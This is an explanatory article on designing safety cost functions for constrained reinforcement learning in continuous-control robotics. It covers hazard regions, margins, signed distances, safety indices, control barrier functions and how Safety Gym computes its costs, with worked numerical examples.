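# Designing safety cost functions for continuous-control tasks: hazard regions, distance-based penalties and their pitfalls

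## What a safety cost function is and how a learning agent uses it

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train software agents by trial and error while keeping them out of states that could cause harm. The agent receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for entering states that the designer wants it to avoid. The safety cost function determines the size of that cost. On tasks with continuous states and actions, such as balancing a pendulum or steering a mobile robot, the designer has to decide where the cost begins, how large it should be and how much total cost to tolerate.

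Suppose a small wheeled robot must drive across a room to a goal without crossing certain marked patches of floor. At every time step the robot is in a *state*, which consists of its position, heading and speed, together with its sensor readings of the patches. It then takes an *action*, which is a pair of numbers that set the driving force and the rate of turn. States and actions vary continuously, so a formula is needed to label states safe or unsafe, because they can't all be listed. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps each state to probabilities of actions. An *episode* is one run, from a starting position until a time limit or some other end. The robot receives a reward at each step, for example in proportion to the distance gained towards the goal in that step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward per episode. If the shortest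 way to the goal crosses a marked patch, a robot trained on this reward alone will probably learn to drive over it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a task. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and the reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost function $c$ and a cost limit $d$. The problem is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

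$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d ,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$. The cost limit is a number that the designer chooses. It applies to the average over episodes, so a single episode may exceed it. The model also allows several cost functions, each with its own limit. Some authors discount, which means that they multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less.

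### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward each time the robot touches a patch would be simpler, but the penalty may be too small to prevent unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing a suite of test tasks of that name, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the profitable choice. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

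The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), describes the difficulty more precisely. A designer who knows how much safety is required cannot work out the right penalty before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may stop the agent from learning anything. A fixed penalty also ignores any requirement that the agent behave safely during training as well as at the end. The paper adds that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. The cost limit expresses that point directly.

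An experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) supports the first of these claims. A simulated four-legged robot was trained to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised its reward but ran up very large costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. The result shows how narrow the usable range of penalties can be, though it comes from one robot on one task, in a paper proposing an alternative to fixed penalties.

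Ray and colleagues also consider the objection that constraints may only shift the problem of specifying good behaviour, since somebody still has to specify the cost function and an error there can produce an unsafe agent. They reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data also work for costs, and they conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks more easily than rewards, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. The reply seems reasonable for learned costs, but it does not answer the objection for costs written by hand. A constrained algorithm limits the value that the cost function returns, so the limit does not cover any danger that the function omits.

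### Two ways to enforce the limit

Most methods in this field need a forecast of cost as well as a record of it. A *cost critic* is a learned estimate of the total future cost from a given state under the current policy. Suppose the robot is on course to spend five steps on a patch at a cost of 1 per step, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. A perfect critic would return about 4.4 ten steps before the patch and about 1.8 a hundred steps before it (calculated from the definition). The critic therefore lets costs inside the patch influence actions the robot takes well outside it.

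A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding a penalty with an adjustable weight. The policy maximises $J_r - \lambda (J_c - d)$, where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost, $d$ is the cost limit, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight, called the *Lagrange multiplier*. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the multiplier by the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha (J_c - d))$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. To take invented numbers, if $d = 25$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, an average cost of 65 raises $\lambda$ to 0.9, and an average of 15 in the next batch lowers it to 0.8. PPO-Lagrangian applies this method to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that discourages large policy changes in a single update. The multiplier always lags behind the policy's behaviour, so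 the cost can overshoot the limit in either direction during training. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a high step size for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows convergence.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, puts the limit inside each update. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it looks for the new policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions. The new policy must stay close to the old one, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, at most $\delta$), and its predicted cost must satisfy

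$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d ,$$

where the cost advantage $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with what the current policy would incur from there on average. The expectation runs over states that the old policy visits and actions that the new one would take. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost. CPO computes its multiplier afresh at every update and so carries no lagging price from one batch to the next.

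CPO comes with a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit after one exact update, but the bound is loose in practice. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the settings that Ji and colleagues use for CPO, the maximum excess is roughly 1,400 times the largest average cost advantage in any state. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound has no effect once that advantage passes about 0.07 (calculated from the published formula).

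Experiments have given conflicting results on which approach keeps to the limit better. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian-type baseline often over- or under-corrected. Ray and colleagues found the reverse on 18 harder environments. At the end of training, CPO's excess over the limit was 0.593 times that of unconstrained PPO, compared with 0.026 times for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian gave up more reward to do this, earning 0.24 times as much as unconstrained PPO, while CPO earned 0.784 times as much. Ray and colleagues left out a learned failure predictor used in the original CPO experiments, which may explain some of the difference. In a later comparison by Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a Lagrangian method also did better than three other constrained algorithms, including CPO, on 10 of 16 tasks. The Lagrangian method did worse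 where rewards and costs were sparse.

An algorithm's implementation also affects how closely it meets the cost limit. On one navigation task, Ji and colleagues measured CPO's final cost at 1.10 times the limit in their own implementation and 1.99 times in OpenAI's earlier one. A policy that ends training above its limit is therefore weak evidence of a flawed cost function, since the algorithm or its implementation could equally be the cause.

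Recent papers extend both lines of work. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) modify PPO's training objective in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* and claim to enforce the limit more tightly than existing methods of the same type. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from CPO's update.

### Unsafe set, hazard region and margin

All of these algorithms respond to the cost function, which may not match what the designer wants to prevent. The *unsafe set* is the set of states that the designer wants the agent never to enter. The *hazard region* is the set of states to which the cost function assigns a positive cost. The *margin* is the distance by which the hazard region extends beyond the unsafe set. A *violation* is a time step that the agent spends in the unsafe set, regardless of the cost assigned to it.

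A point robot moves 0.02 m per step in a room with a marked circular patch of radius 0.3 m. The designer assigns a cost of 1 to every step within 0.5 m of the patch's centre, so the hazard region includes a 0.2 m margin around the patch. If the robot drives past in a straight line whose closest point is 0.4 m from the centre, it travels 0.6 m inside the hazard region and accumulates a cost of 30, but it commits no violations because it never touches the patch.

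Suppose the designer typed 0.2 m by mistake, so that the hazard region is smaller than the patch. A robot that passes 0.24 m from the centre then spends 18 steps on the patch but incurs no cost. If every episode went this way, a cost limit of 25 would forbid the harmless path and permit the harmful one. Anyone who looked only at the recorded cost would rank the two robots in the wrong order. These figures are calculated from the geometry of an invented example.

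A designer can also deliberately make the hazard region wider than the unsafe set. Achiam and colleagues divided states into safe and unsafe and assigned a cost of 1 to each step in an unsafe state. For most of their tasks, they added a second term equal to the probability, according to a learned model, that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Safe states therefore also had a cost when the robot was likely to enter an unsafe one soon, and the width of the added region depended on the robot's motion rather than a fixed distance in metres. They intended the extra term as a factor of safety against the approximations in CPO. Because they kept the original cost as a separate measure, they could score the trained policies on it alone. The extra term generally improved adherence to the limit and made up for almost all of the approximation error.

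### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Many published experiments on safety costs use one of two related suites of simulated tasks. OpenAI released one of them, Safety Gym (Ray et al.), in November 2019. Its simplest robot, Point, moves in a plane with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo is a quadruped with three controls for each leg. The robot must reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press a series of highlighted buttons (Button) or push a box to a series of positions (Push).

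The obstacles called hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, much like the marked patches above. Vases are fragile and move when the robot hits them, pillars are rigid, and gremlins move about. In the Button task, the wrong buttons also count as obstacles. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route. Eighteen of the 27 ready-made environments have constraints. By default, each step with an unsafe interaction incurs a cost of 1.

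Hitting an obstacle does not always add to the safety cost. For example, the easier constrained version of the Goal task contains a vase that the robot can hit without incurring any cost.

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, which allows unsafe interactions on 2.5% of steps on average. The suite has no set limit, and the researchers leave that choice to the system's designer.

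Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium to succeed Safety Gym, partly because Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, which connects it to the MuJoCo physics simulator and lost support after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium also adds tasks with several agents, tasks in which the agent receives only camera images, and a pair of simulated robotic hands. The table omits these additions.

| | Safety Gym (2019) | Safety-Gymnasium (2023) |
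|---|---|---|
| Main robots | Point, Car, Doggo | Point, Car, Doggo, Racecar, Ant |
| Tasks | Goal, Button, Push | Goal, Button, Push, Circle, Run, Velocity |
| Sources of cost | Hazards, vases, pillars, gremlins, wrong buttons | Hazards, vases, pillars, gremlins, boundary walls, speed limits |
| Cost limit in the authors' experiments | 25 | 25 |

The shared limit of 25 is a convention, and meeting it requires very different amounts of caution across tasks. Ji and colleagues report that an unconstrained PPO agent averages a cost of 48.2 per episode for Point on the easier Goal task and 828.5 for Doggo on the easier Circle task. Meeting the limit therefore means cutting cost by about 48% in the first case and 97% in the second (calculated from their figures).

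Other suites cover different robots. Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym has 16 environments, including some with a drone, and evaluates safety only at the end of training. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) extend Safety Gym in *GUARD* with robots such as arms, drones and walkers, arguing that existing suites offered too few.

It is harder to say which suite dominates in 2025 and 2026. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) ranks Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, but it predates Safety-Gymnasium. New projects have a practical reason to prefer Safety-Gymnasium because mujoco-py is no longer supported, but confirming that they do would require a count of recent papers.

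## Turning a safety rule into a region of state space

The obstacles in Safety Gym and its successors come with their costs already coded, but a designer with a new robot has to turn a rule such as "keep 0.3 m from the pillar" into a formula. Papers on learning algorithms often skip this step. For example, Zhang, Wu and Boulet (2023), in *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control*, assume they know the unsafe states, treat all others as safe, and use a cost of 1 or 0.

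The formula is a function $g(s)$ that is positive if the state $s$ is safe and zero or negative if it is unsafe. The corresponding indicator cost is 1 when $g(s) \le 0$ and 0 otherwise.

### From a sentence to a function

For the pillar, the designer measures the gap between the robot and the pillar's surface. If the robot is a point at position $p$ and the pillar is a circle of radius 0.2 m centred at $o$, the gap is $\lVert p-o\rVert - 0.2$, where the double bars mean straight-line distance. The rule requires a gap of at least 0.3 m, and subtracting that minimum gives $g(s) = \lVert p-o\rVert - 0.5$. Corridor and speed rules set upper limits, so the designer subtracts the measured quantity from the limit instead. The table uses invented dimensions.

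| Rule | $g(s)$ | A safe state | An unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.3 m from the pillar | $\lVert p-o\rVert - 0.5$ | 0.9 m from the centre: $g = 0.4$ | 0.45 m from the centre: $g = -0.05$ |
| Stay inside a corridor 2 m wide, with $y$ measured from its centre line | $1 - \lvert y\rvert$ | $y = 0.7$ m: $g = 0.3$ | $y = -1.2$ m: $g = -0.2$ |
| Stay below 1.5 m/s | $1.5 - \lvert v\rvert$ | 1.0 m/s: $g = 0.5$ | 1.8 m/s: $g = -0.3$ |

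Papers use different sign conventions. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines the safe states by $h(x) \ge 0$, whereas *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) defines them by $h(x) \le 0$. A designer who copies a formula from one paper into code written for the other will mark the pillar as safe and the rest of the room as hazardous. Evaluating $g$ at one state on each side of the boundary, as in the table, catches the mistake.

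States exactly on the boundary can also cause trouble. A robot will rarely be exactly 0.3 m from a pillar, but a controller that caps speed at 1.5 m/s can hold the robot at exactly that speed for hundreds of steps. Under the third rule, each of those steps has $g = 0$ and incurs a cost. Setting the rule's limit slightly above the controller's cap avoids these costs.

### Signed distance

The first two functions in the table are signed distances. The *signed distance* to a region is the distance to its boundary, positive outside the region and negative inside. For the corridor, the region is everything beyond the walls.

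Other functions can have the same sign as the signed distance everywhere but a different scale. The function $\lVert p-o\rVert^2 - 0.25$ also changes sign 0.5 m from the pillar's centre, so it produces the same indicator cost. The two functions stop being interchangeable once the designer adds a margin, because a margin in metres needs a function measured in metres. Applying the cost wherever the signed distance is at most 0.2 extends the region by 0.2 m. The same threshold on the squared version extends it by 0.17 m, and by only 0.05 m if the unsafe circle has a radius of 2 m.

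### Joining several rules

A state satisfies two rules only if both functions are positive, so the joint function is their minimum, $g = \min(g_1, g_2)$. If a rule has an exception, satisfying either condition is enough, so the joint function is the maximum. The rule "Keep 0.3 m from the pillar unless moving slower than 0.1 m/s" becomes $\max(\lVert p-o\rVert - 0.5,\ 0.1 - \lvert v\rvert)$. To add the corridor, the designer takes the minimum of this expression and $1 - \lvert y\rvert$.

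Ames and colleagues describe a walking robot that must place each foot on a stepping stone. They keep the moving foot inside one circle and outside another, so that its path ends on the stone. The two functions are $R_1 - \lVert O_1 - F\rVert$ and $\lVert O_2 - F\rVert - R_2$, where $F$ is the position of the foot, $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the centres of the circles, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their radii. The allowed region is where the smaller of the two functions is at least zero, but they enforce the two conditions separately. Their method needs functions with continuous derivatives, and the minimum of two functions has a kink where they are equal.

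The minimum always has the correct sign, but its size can be misleading. If one rule is in metres and the other in metres per second, the result switches units as the robot moves. Dividing each function by a typical value first makes the sizes comparable. Overlapping or touching regions cause a different error. Suppose two square patches with 1 m sides share an edge. At the midpoint of that edge, both signed distances are 0, so their minimum is also 0, although the nearest safe floor is 0.5 m away. An indicator cost is unaffected, but a distance-based cost would be as low in the middle of the hazard as at its outer edge.

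### Which point on the robot to measure

So far $p$ has been a single point, usually the robot's centre, but a real robot has a body and may have limbs or a load. In *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, Wei and Liu (2019) instead measure the distance between the closest pair of points, one on the robot and one on the obstacle.

Suppose a round robot of radius 0.1 m carries a thin plank 0.6 m long, centred on its body, and the robot's centre is 0.5 m from the pillar's surface. If the plank points at the pillar, the true gap is 0.2 m and the robot has broken the 0.3 m rule. If the plank lies sideways, the gap is 0.4 m. The distance from the robot's centre is 0.5 m in both cases, so a cost function based on it would miss the violation. The correct $g$ depends on the robot's heading as well as its position.

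Treating the robot as a disc that reaches as far as its longest part takes less computation. This never misses a violation, but it rules out some routes the robot could safely use. To pass between two pillars while staying 0.3 m from each, a disc of radius 0.3 m needs a gap of 1.2 m, whereas the same robot with its plank aligned to the path needs 0.8 m (calculated from the dimensions above). A disc is a poor approximation for an arm, whose shape changes constantly. In *Ensuring safety in human-robot coexistence environment*, Tsai, Hu and Tomizuka (2014) attach ellipsoidal coordinates to each link of the arm to represent its distance from a human worker, and take the arm's momentum into account.

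### Why position is not enough

Momentum matters because a robot cannot stop at once. Suppose it drives straight at a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at no more than $a$. It needs $v/a$ seconds to stop, and its average speed while braking is $v/2$, so it travels

$$\frac{v}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{a} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. At 2 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², that is 2 m. If the robot is 1 m from the wall and cannot turn aside, it will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s even under full braking. A function based on position alone still returns $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ for that state and labels it safe.

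*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) defines that region as the set of states from which the robot will hit an obstacle whatever actions it takes. At zero speed, the region is the same as the obstacle. It grows with the square of the speed, but only on the side from which the robot approaches. *Inevitable collision states*, a paper on robot motion planning, defines the same idea to cover moving obstacles as well.

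The exact set is hard to compute. In two dimensions a robot may be able to swerve around a small obstacle, so using stopping distance alone would wrongly include some recoverable states. LaValle also describes a small aeroplane that flies into a network of caves and may be unable to avoid a crash from the moment it enters, in which case every state in the cave belongs to the set. He concludes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a given state is in the set. Designers therefore use approximations that are easier to calculate.

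Control theorists express the requirement through *forward invariance*. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (2026) calls a system safe with respect to a specified set of states if that set contains a forward-invariant subset. For the wall, one such subset consists of the states where

$$g(s) = d - 0.3 - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

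is at least zero, where $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ is the speed towards it (zero if the robot is moving away). At 2 m/s the boundary lies 2.3 m from the wall.

A cost critic can learn part of this, but only from collisions or near-collisions during training, and it starts with no information about braking. Including speed in $g$ provides that information from the first episode.

### The safety index

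Liu and Tomizuka proposed one way to include speed in 2014, as part of a control method called the safe set algorithm. Wei and Liu give their *safety index* as

$$\varphi = d_{\min}^2 - d^2 - k\,\dot d ,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed, $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes (negative when the robot approaches), and $k > 0$ sets how much the approach speed counts. A higher value means more danger. The algorithm leaves the robot's intended action alone while $\varphi$ is negative. Once $\varphi$ reaches zero, it substitutes the closest action that makes $\varphi$ fall.

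With $d_{\min} = 0.3$ m and $k = 1$, a stationary robot 1 m from the wall has $\varphi = -0.91$, and one approaching at 2 m/s has $\varphi = 1.09$. The index separates these two states, which position alone cannot do. But at 2 m/s the index reaches zero only 1.45 m from the wall, and the robot needs 2.3 m to stop in time. Raising $k$ to 2.6 moves the boundary at that speed to 2.3 m and is also enough for all lower speeds (calculated from the two formulas). The right value of $k$ therefore depends on the brakes. Wei and Liu avoid the problem by assuming that the control input has no limit, which is not true of any real robot.

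*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) addresses limited controls and uses the more general form $\varphi = \sigma + d_{\min}^n - d^n - k\dot d$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed offset and the exponent $n$ changes how the index depends on distance. Its design rule sets $\sigma = 0$ and $n = 1$, and chooses $k$ from sampled data on how the robot responds to control. With these settings, $k$ is a time in seconds, and the robot above needs $k = 1$ to be safe at up to 2 m/s. At lower speeds, both this form and the squared form require more clearance than the robot needs to brake. At 1 m/s the robot needs 0.8 m, but the $n = 1$ form requires 1.3 m and the squared form with $k = 2.6$ requires about 1.6 m (calculated from the formulas). Zhao and colleagues report almost no safety violations during learning in simulation.

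A cost function based on the index should also include the original distance rule, because the index can rate a state as safe when the robot is too close to the obstacle. For example, with $k = 1$, a robot 0.2 m from the obstacle and moving away at 1 m/s has $\varphi = -0.95$, although it is inside the forbidden 0.3 m. The published guarantee covers only states that satisfy both conditions. Taking $g = \min(d - d_{\min},\ -\varphi)$ applies both.

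### Control barrier functions

Ames and colleagues describe the other approach. They write the robot's motion as $\dot x = f(x) + G(x)u$, where $x$ is the state, $\dot x$ is its rate of change, $u$ is the action, $f(x)$ is the motion that would occur without any control, and $G(x)u$ is the effect of the action. (They use a lower-case $g$ for $G$.) A function $h$ that is non-negative on the safe set is a *control barrier function* if, in every state, some available action satisfies

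$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + G(x)u\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ measures how $h$ changes with each part of the state, so the left side is the rate of change of $h$ under action $u$. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing and passes through zero. If $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, for example, $h$ can fall at up to 1 m/s when it equals 2 m, but at no more than 0.1 m/s when it equals 0.2 m. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, it cannot fall at all, so the robot cannot leave the safe set.

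Distance alone fails this test when the robot's actions are forces. The distance to the wall shrinks at rate $v$, and no action can change $v$ instantly, so a robot that approaches too fast has no action that meets the condition. Ames and colleagues solve this by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defining $h(x)$ as the smallest clearance the robot would have if it began the manoeuvre now. For the wall, this gives $h = d - 0.3 - v^2/(2a)$, the same function as the stopping-distance argument. The derivative of $h$ is zero under full braking, so full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set.

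A simpler function for a car following another is $h = D - \tau v_f$, where $D$ is the distance to the car ahead, $v_f$ is the follower's speed and $\tau$ is the minimum time gap in seconds. It has the same linear form as the safety index with $n = 1$.

Wei and Liu compared the safe set algorithm and the barrier method as controllers in simulation, using 40 test scenarios of 30 seconds each and robots that ranged from a ball to a four-jointed arm. The safe set algorithm intervened less often but more sharply than the barrier method. Neither was better on every test, and a hybrid of the two gave the best results on most of them.

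These differences matter less for a cost function, which needs only the region. The guarantees do not carry over, because they depend on the controller ruling out every action that breaks the condition. An agent in a constrained Markov decision process may still take such an action and incur the cost.

### What the agent can observe

The stopping distance depends on the braking limit $a$, which the agent may be unable to measure. If braking weakens in proportion to friction, halving the friction doubles the stopping distance from 2 m to 4 m. The agent may also be unable to detect the hazard itself. Suppose a patch lies on a robot's direct route in half of all episodes, crossing it takes 20 steps, and the robot has no sensor that detects it. The robot cannot tell which episodes contain the patch, so it must either always take the direct route or always detour. Always taking the direct route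 gives an average cost of 10 per episode, well under a limit of 25, yet half of the episodes contain 20 violations. A cost critic with the same inputs can only learn the average. The designer can add a sensor reading to the agent's inputs, or give the agent memory so that it can infer what it cannot sense.

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) build the hazard region from the sensed positions of nearby obstacles, $X_1, \dots, X_M$. The cost at each step is 1 if the distance from the robot to the nearest of these positions is at most a safe distance, and 0 otherwise. The region therefore moves with the obstacles and requires no map, but an obstacle that the sensor misses has no region around it.

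Gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping vary between episodes, and the policy does not receive their values. Instead, a learned model summarises the robot's recent movements in a few numbers that describe how the robot currently responds, and the policy receives these as extra inputs. Before each action, a filter can also sample several candidate actions and predict where each would lead. It subtracts one error allowance for the robot's position and another for the obstacles' positions from the predicted clearance, and rejects any action with no clearance left. If it rejects every candidate, it takes the one with the most clearance.

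Kwon and colleagues tested the Point and Car robots on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of zero. They then moved the hidden values outside the training range and added obstacles. The new method balanced reward and cost better across the tasks than six competing algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true hidden values. CPO kept its costs low but lost reward. The new method combines the filter and the inferred inputs with a modified training objective, and the full combination worked better than the filter or the objective alone. The results come from simulation with three training runs per method, and the model had already learned from 1,000 episodes of driving. The results support building the region from sensors when the sensors are reliable, but the study did not compare this with other ways of defining the region.

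*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) addresses a related problem for control barrier functions, where the controller has only an estimate of the state.

### Hazards crossed between time steps

Even with a correct $g$ and full information, the cost can miss violations because the simulator usually evaluates it only once per time step. A robot that moves at 2 m/s with a step of 0.1 s travels 0.2 m between checks. If it drives straight across an unsafe strip 0.15 m wide, it can be just before the strip at one check and just past it at the next. This happens on a quarter of crossings if every starting offset is equally likely. To guarantee a check inside it, the strip must be at least as wide as the distance the robot travels in one step.

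Large obstacles have the same problem at their edges. A robot moving at this speed can clip a circular patch of radius 0.3 m without a penalty if it passes more than about 0.28 m from the centre, because its path inside the patch is then shorter than 0.2 m.

The missed crossings do not bias the average cost. Each crossing is charged 0.75 times on average, which equals the time spent inside the strip divided by the step length. Missing some crossings may be acceptable if damage is proportional to exposure, as with heat. But if a single touch breaks something, the record misses a quarter of the breakages.

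The simplest remedy is to check more often, which *Motion Planning in Higher Dimensions* describes as taking small steps along the path. Ten checks per time step reduce the spacing to 0.02 m at ten times the computation, but a thinner strip can still slip through. For a circular unsafe region of radius $r$ centred at $c$, the designer can instead check the whole straight segment between successive positions $p_0$ and $p_1$. The closest point on the segment is $p_0 + q(p_1 - p_0)$, where

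$$q = \frac{(c - p_0)\cdot(p_1 - p_0)}{\lVert p_1 - p_0\rVert^2},$$

with $q$ set to 0 if it is negative and to 1 if it exceeds 1. If that point is within $r$ of the centre, the step incurs the cost, so the lowest $g$ on the segment decides. This is exact for straight motion and nearly exact for gentle curves.

Changing the check also changes the total cost, so a cost limit chosen for one method will not suit the other. In the strip example, the average cost per crossing, calculated from the geometry, rises from 0.75 to 1.75 because every step whose path touches the strip now counts.

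For robots with complicated shapes, *Continuous Collision Checking* (Lamiraux, 2019) combines the distance between two bodies with an upper bound on the speed of every point on one relative to the other. If a robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle and no part of it can approach faster than 2 m/s, it cannot hit the obstacle in the next 0.25 s, so the checker can skip that interval. The bound must cover the fastest point on the body. If the robot with the plank turns on the spot at 2 radians per second, its centre stays still while the plank's ends move at 0.6 m/s.

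Kwon and colleagues use a similar bound to save computation. Their filter runs only when the robot could come too close within one step, and it was active on roughly 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task.

Safe controllers face the same difficulty. Breeden and colleagues point out that meeting the barrier condition only at the sampled moments does not ensure safety. They tighten the condition by a term that grows with the step length and bounds how much can change before the next sample. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead compares $h$ at the start and end of each step and adds a buffer, so that the guarantee also holds between samples. Such corrections leave the system less room to move. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, and their less restrictive conditions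 allowed tasks to be completed that earlier conditions had made impossible.

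## Charging a fixed cost for each step inside the region

The simplest cost for a hazard region defined by a formula is the indicator cost, which is 1 for each step inside the region and 0 for each step outside. Its total for an episode is the number of steps the agent spent inside. Multiplying this total by the step length gives the time spent inside in seconds, and dividing it by the number of steps in the episode gives the fraction of the episode spent inside. MASA, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, passes an episode if this fraction is no higher than a chosen value.

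The average total cost per episode depends on both how often the agent enters the region and how long it stays. If each step inside has a cost of 1, an average of 10 could mean 10 steps in every episode or 100 steps in one episode out of ten, and a limit on the average does not distinguish between these cases.

### What the indicator cost teaches

Suppose a robot drives in a straight line across a circular patch of radius $R = 0.3$ m, and the hazard region has no margin. If the path's closest point is a distance $b$ from the centre and the robot moves $\ell$ metres per step, the cost is about

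$$N(b) = \frac{2\sqrt{R^2 - b^2}}{\ell}$$

for $b < R$, and zero otherwise. The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| Closest distance to the centre | Cost at 0.02 m per step | Cost at 0.04 m per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 30 | 15 |
| 0.1 m | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| 0.2 m | 22.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.29 m | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 m or more | 0 | 0 |

A fixed cost per step does not depend on how deep the robot is inside the region. Paths near the centre cost more only because they are longer. If the region has a long straight edge and the robot drives parallel to it for 30 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, the total is 30 whether the robot is 1 cm or 1 m inside. A fixed cost is therefore a poor match for a hazard that gets worse towards the middle, such as a pond.

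The incentive to steer away is also uneven. At the slower speed, moving the path from the centre to 0.1 m from the centre saves fewer than 2 steps, while moving it from 0.2 m to 0.3 m saves 22. A policy that starts by driving through the middle therefore gains almost nothing from a small change of course. The cost still favours leaving, because the total future cost falls as the robot nears the edge. The shortest way out takes 15 steps from the centre and 5 from 0.1 m inside the edge.

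A robot can skim the edge of the patch without incurring any cost. If the start and the goal lie 1 m either side of the patch's centre, the shortest such path is 2.09 m long and follows the edge for 0.18 m. Staying 5 cm clear of the patch adds about 3 cm to the journey and doesn't reduce the cost, so a reward for speed favours the edge. During training the policy picks its actions partly at random, so a robot at the edge will sometimes enter the patch. The expected cost therefore pushes the robot outward a little, but the size of the resulting gap depends on the policy's randomness and not on a choice by the designer. The gap may be too small for a real robot whose position sensor has errors.

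With a fixed cost per step, a fast crossing accumulates less cost than a slow one. A robot that drives through the centre at 0.02 m per step exceeds a cost limit of 25, but it can meet the limit by driving 20% faster on the same route. This is sensible if the hazard is heat, because less time inside means less damage. In a person's workspace, however, it rewards the wrong behaviour, since doubling the speed halves the cost but quadruples the energy of a collision. Ray and colleagues argue that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk, but this holds for an indicator cost only when each step inside is about equally harmful. A designer who wants to discourage fast crossings can add a speed rule or use a region that grows with stopping distance.

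### How Safety Gym computes its hazard cost

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium use indicator costs by default, but some descriptions give a formula that depends on how far the robot is inside the hazard. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation gives the hazard cost as $k(R - d)$ when the robot is inside the circle, where $d$ is the distance from the robot to the hazard's centre, $R$ is the hazard's radius and $k$ is a scale factor, so someone who read only that page would think the default cost is distance-based.

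By default, Safety Gym converts the cost of each step to either 0 or 1. The setting that does this, `constrain_indicator`, is explained in a comment in *engine.py*, the file that builds Safety Gym's environments. Safety-Gymnasium's *base task* page lists the same setting with the same default. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to another software library, states that every positive cost becomes 1. With $k = 1$, a robot 0.2 m from the centre of a hazard of radius 0.3 m therefore first gets a cost of 0.1, which is then converted to 1. Ray and colleagues confirm that all their benchmark environments use indicator costs.

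With the setting off, a straight crossing through the centre at 0.02 m per step incurs a total cost of about 4.5 instead of 30 (calculated from the formula). A limit of 25 would allow five such crossings, but not even one with the indicator.

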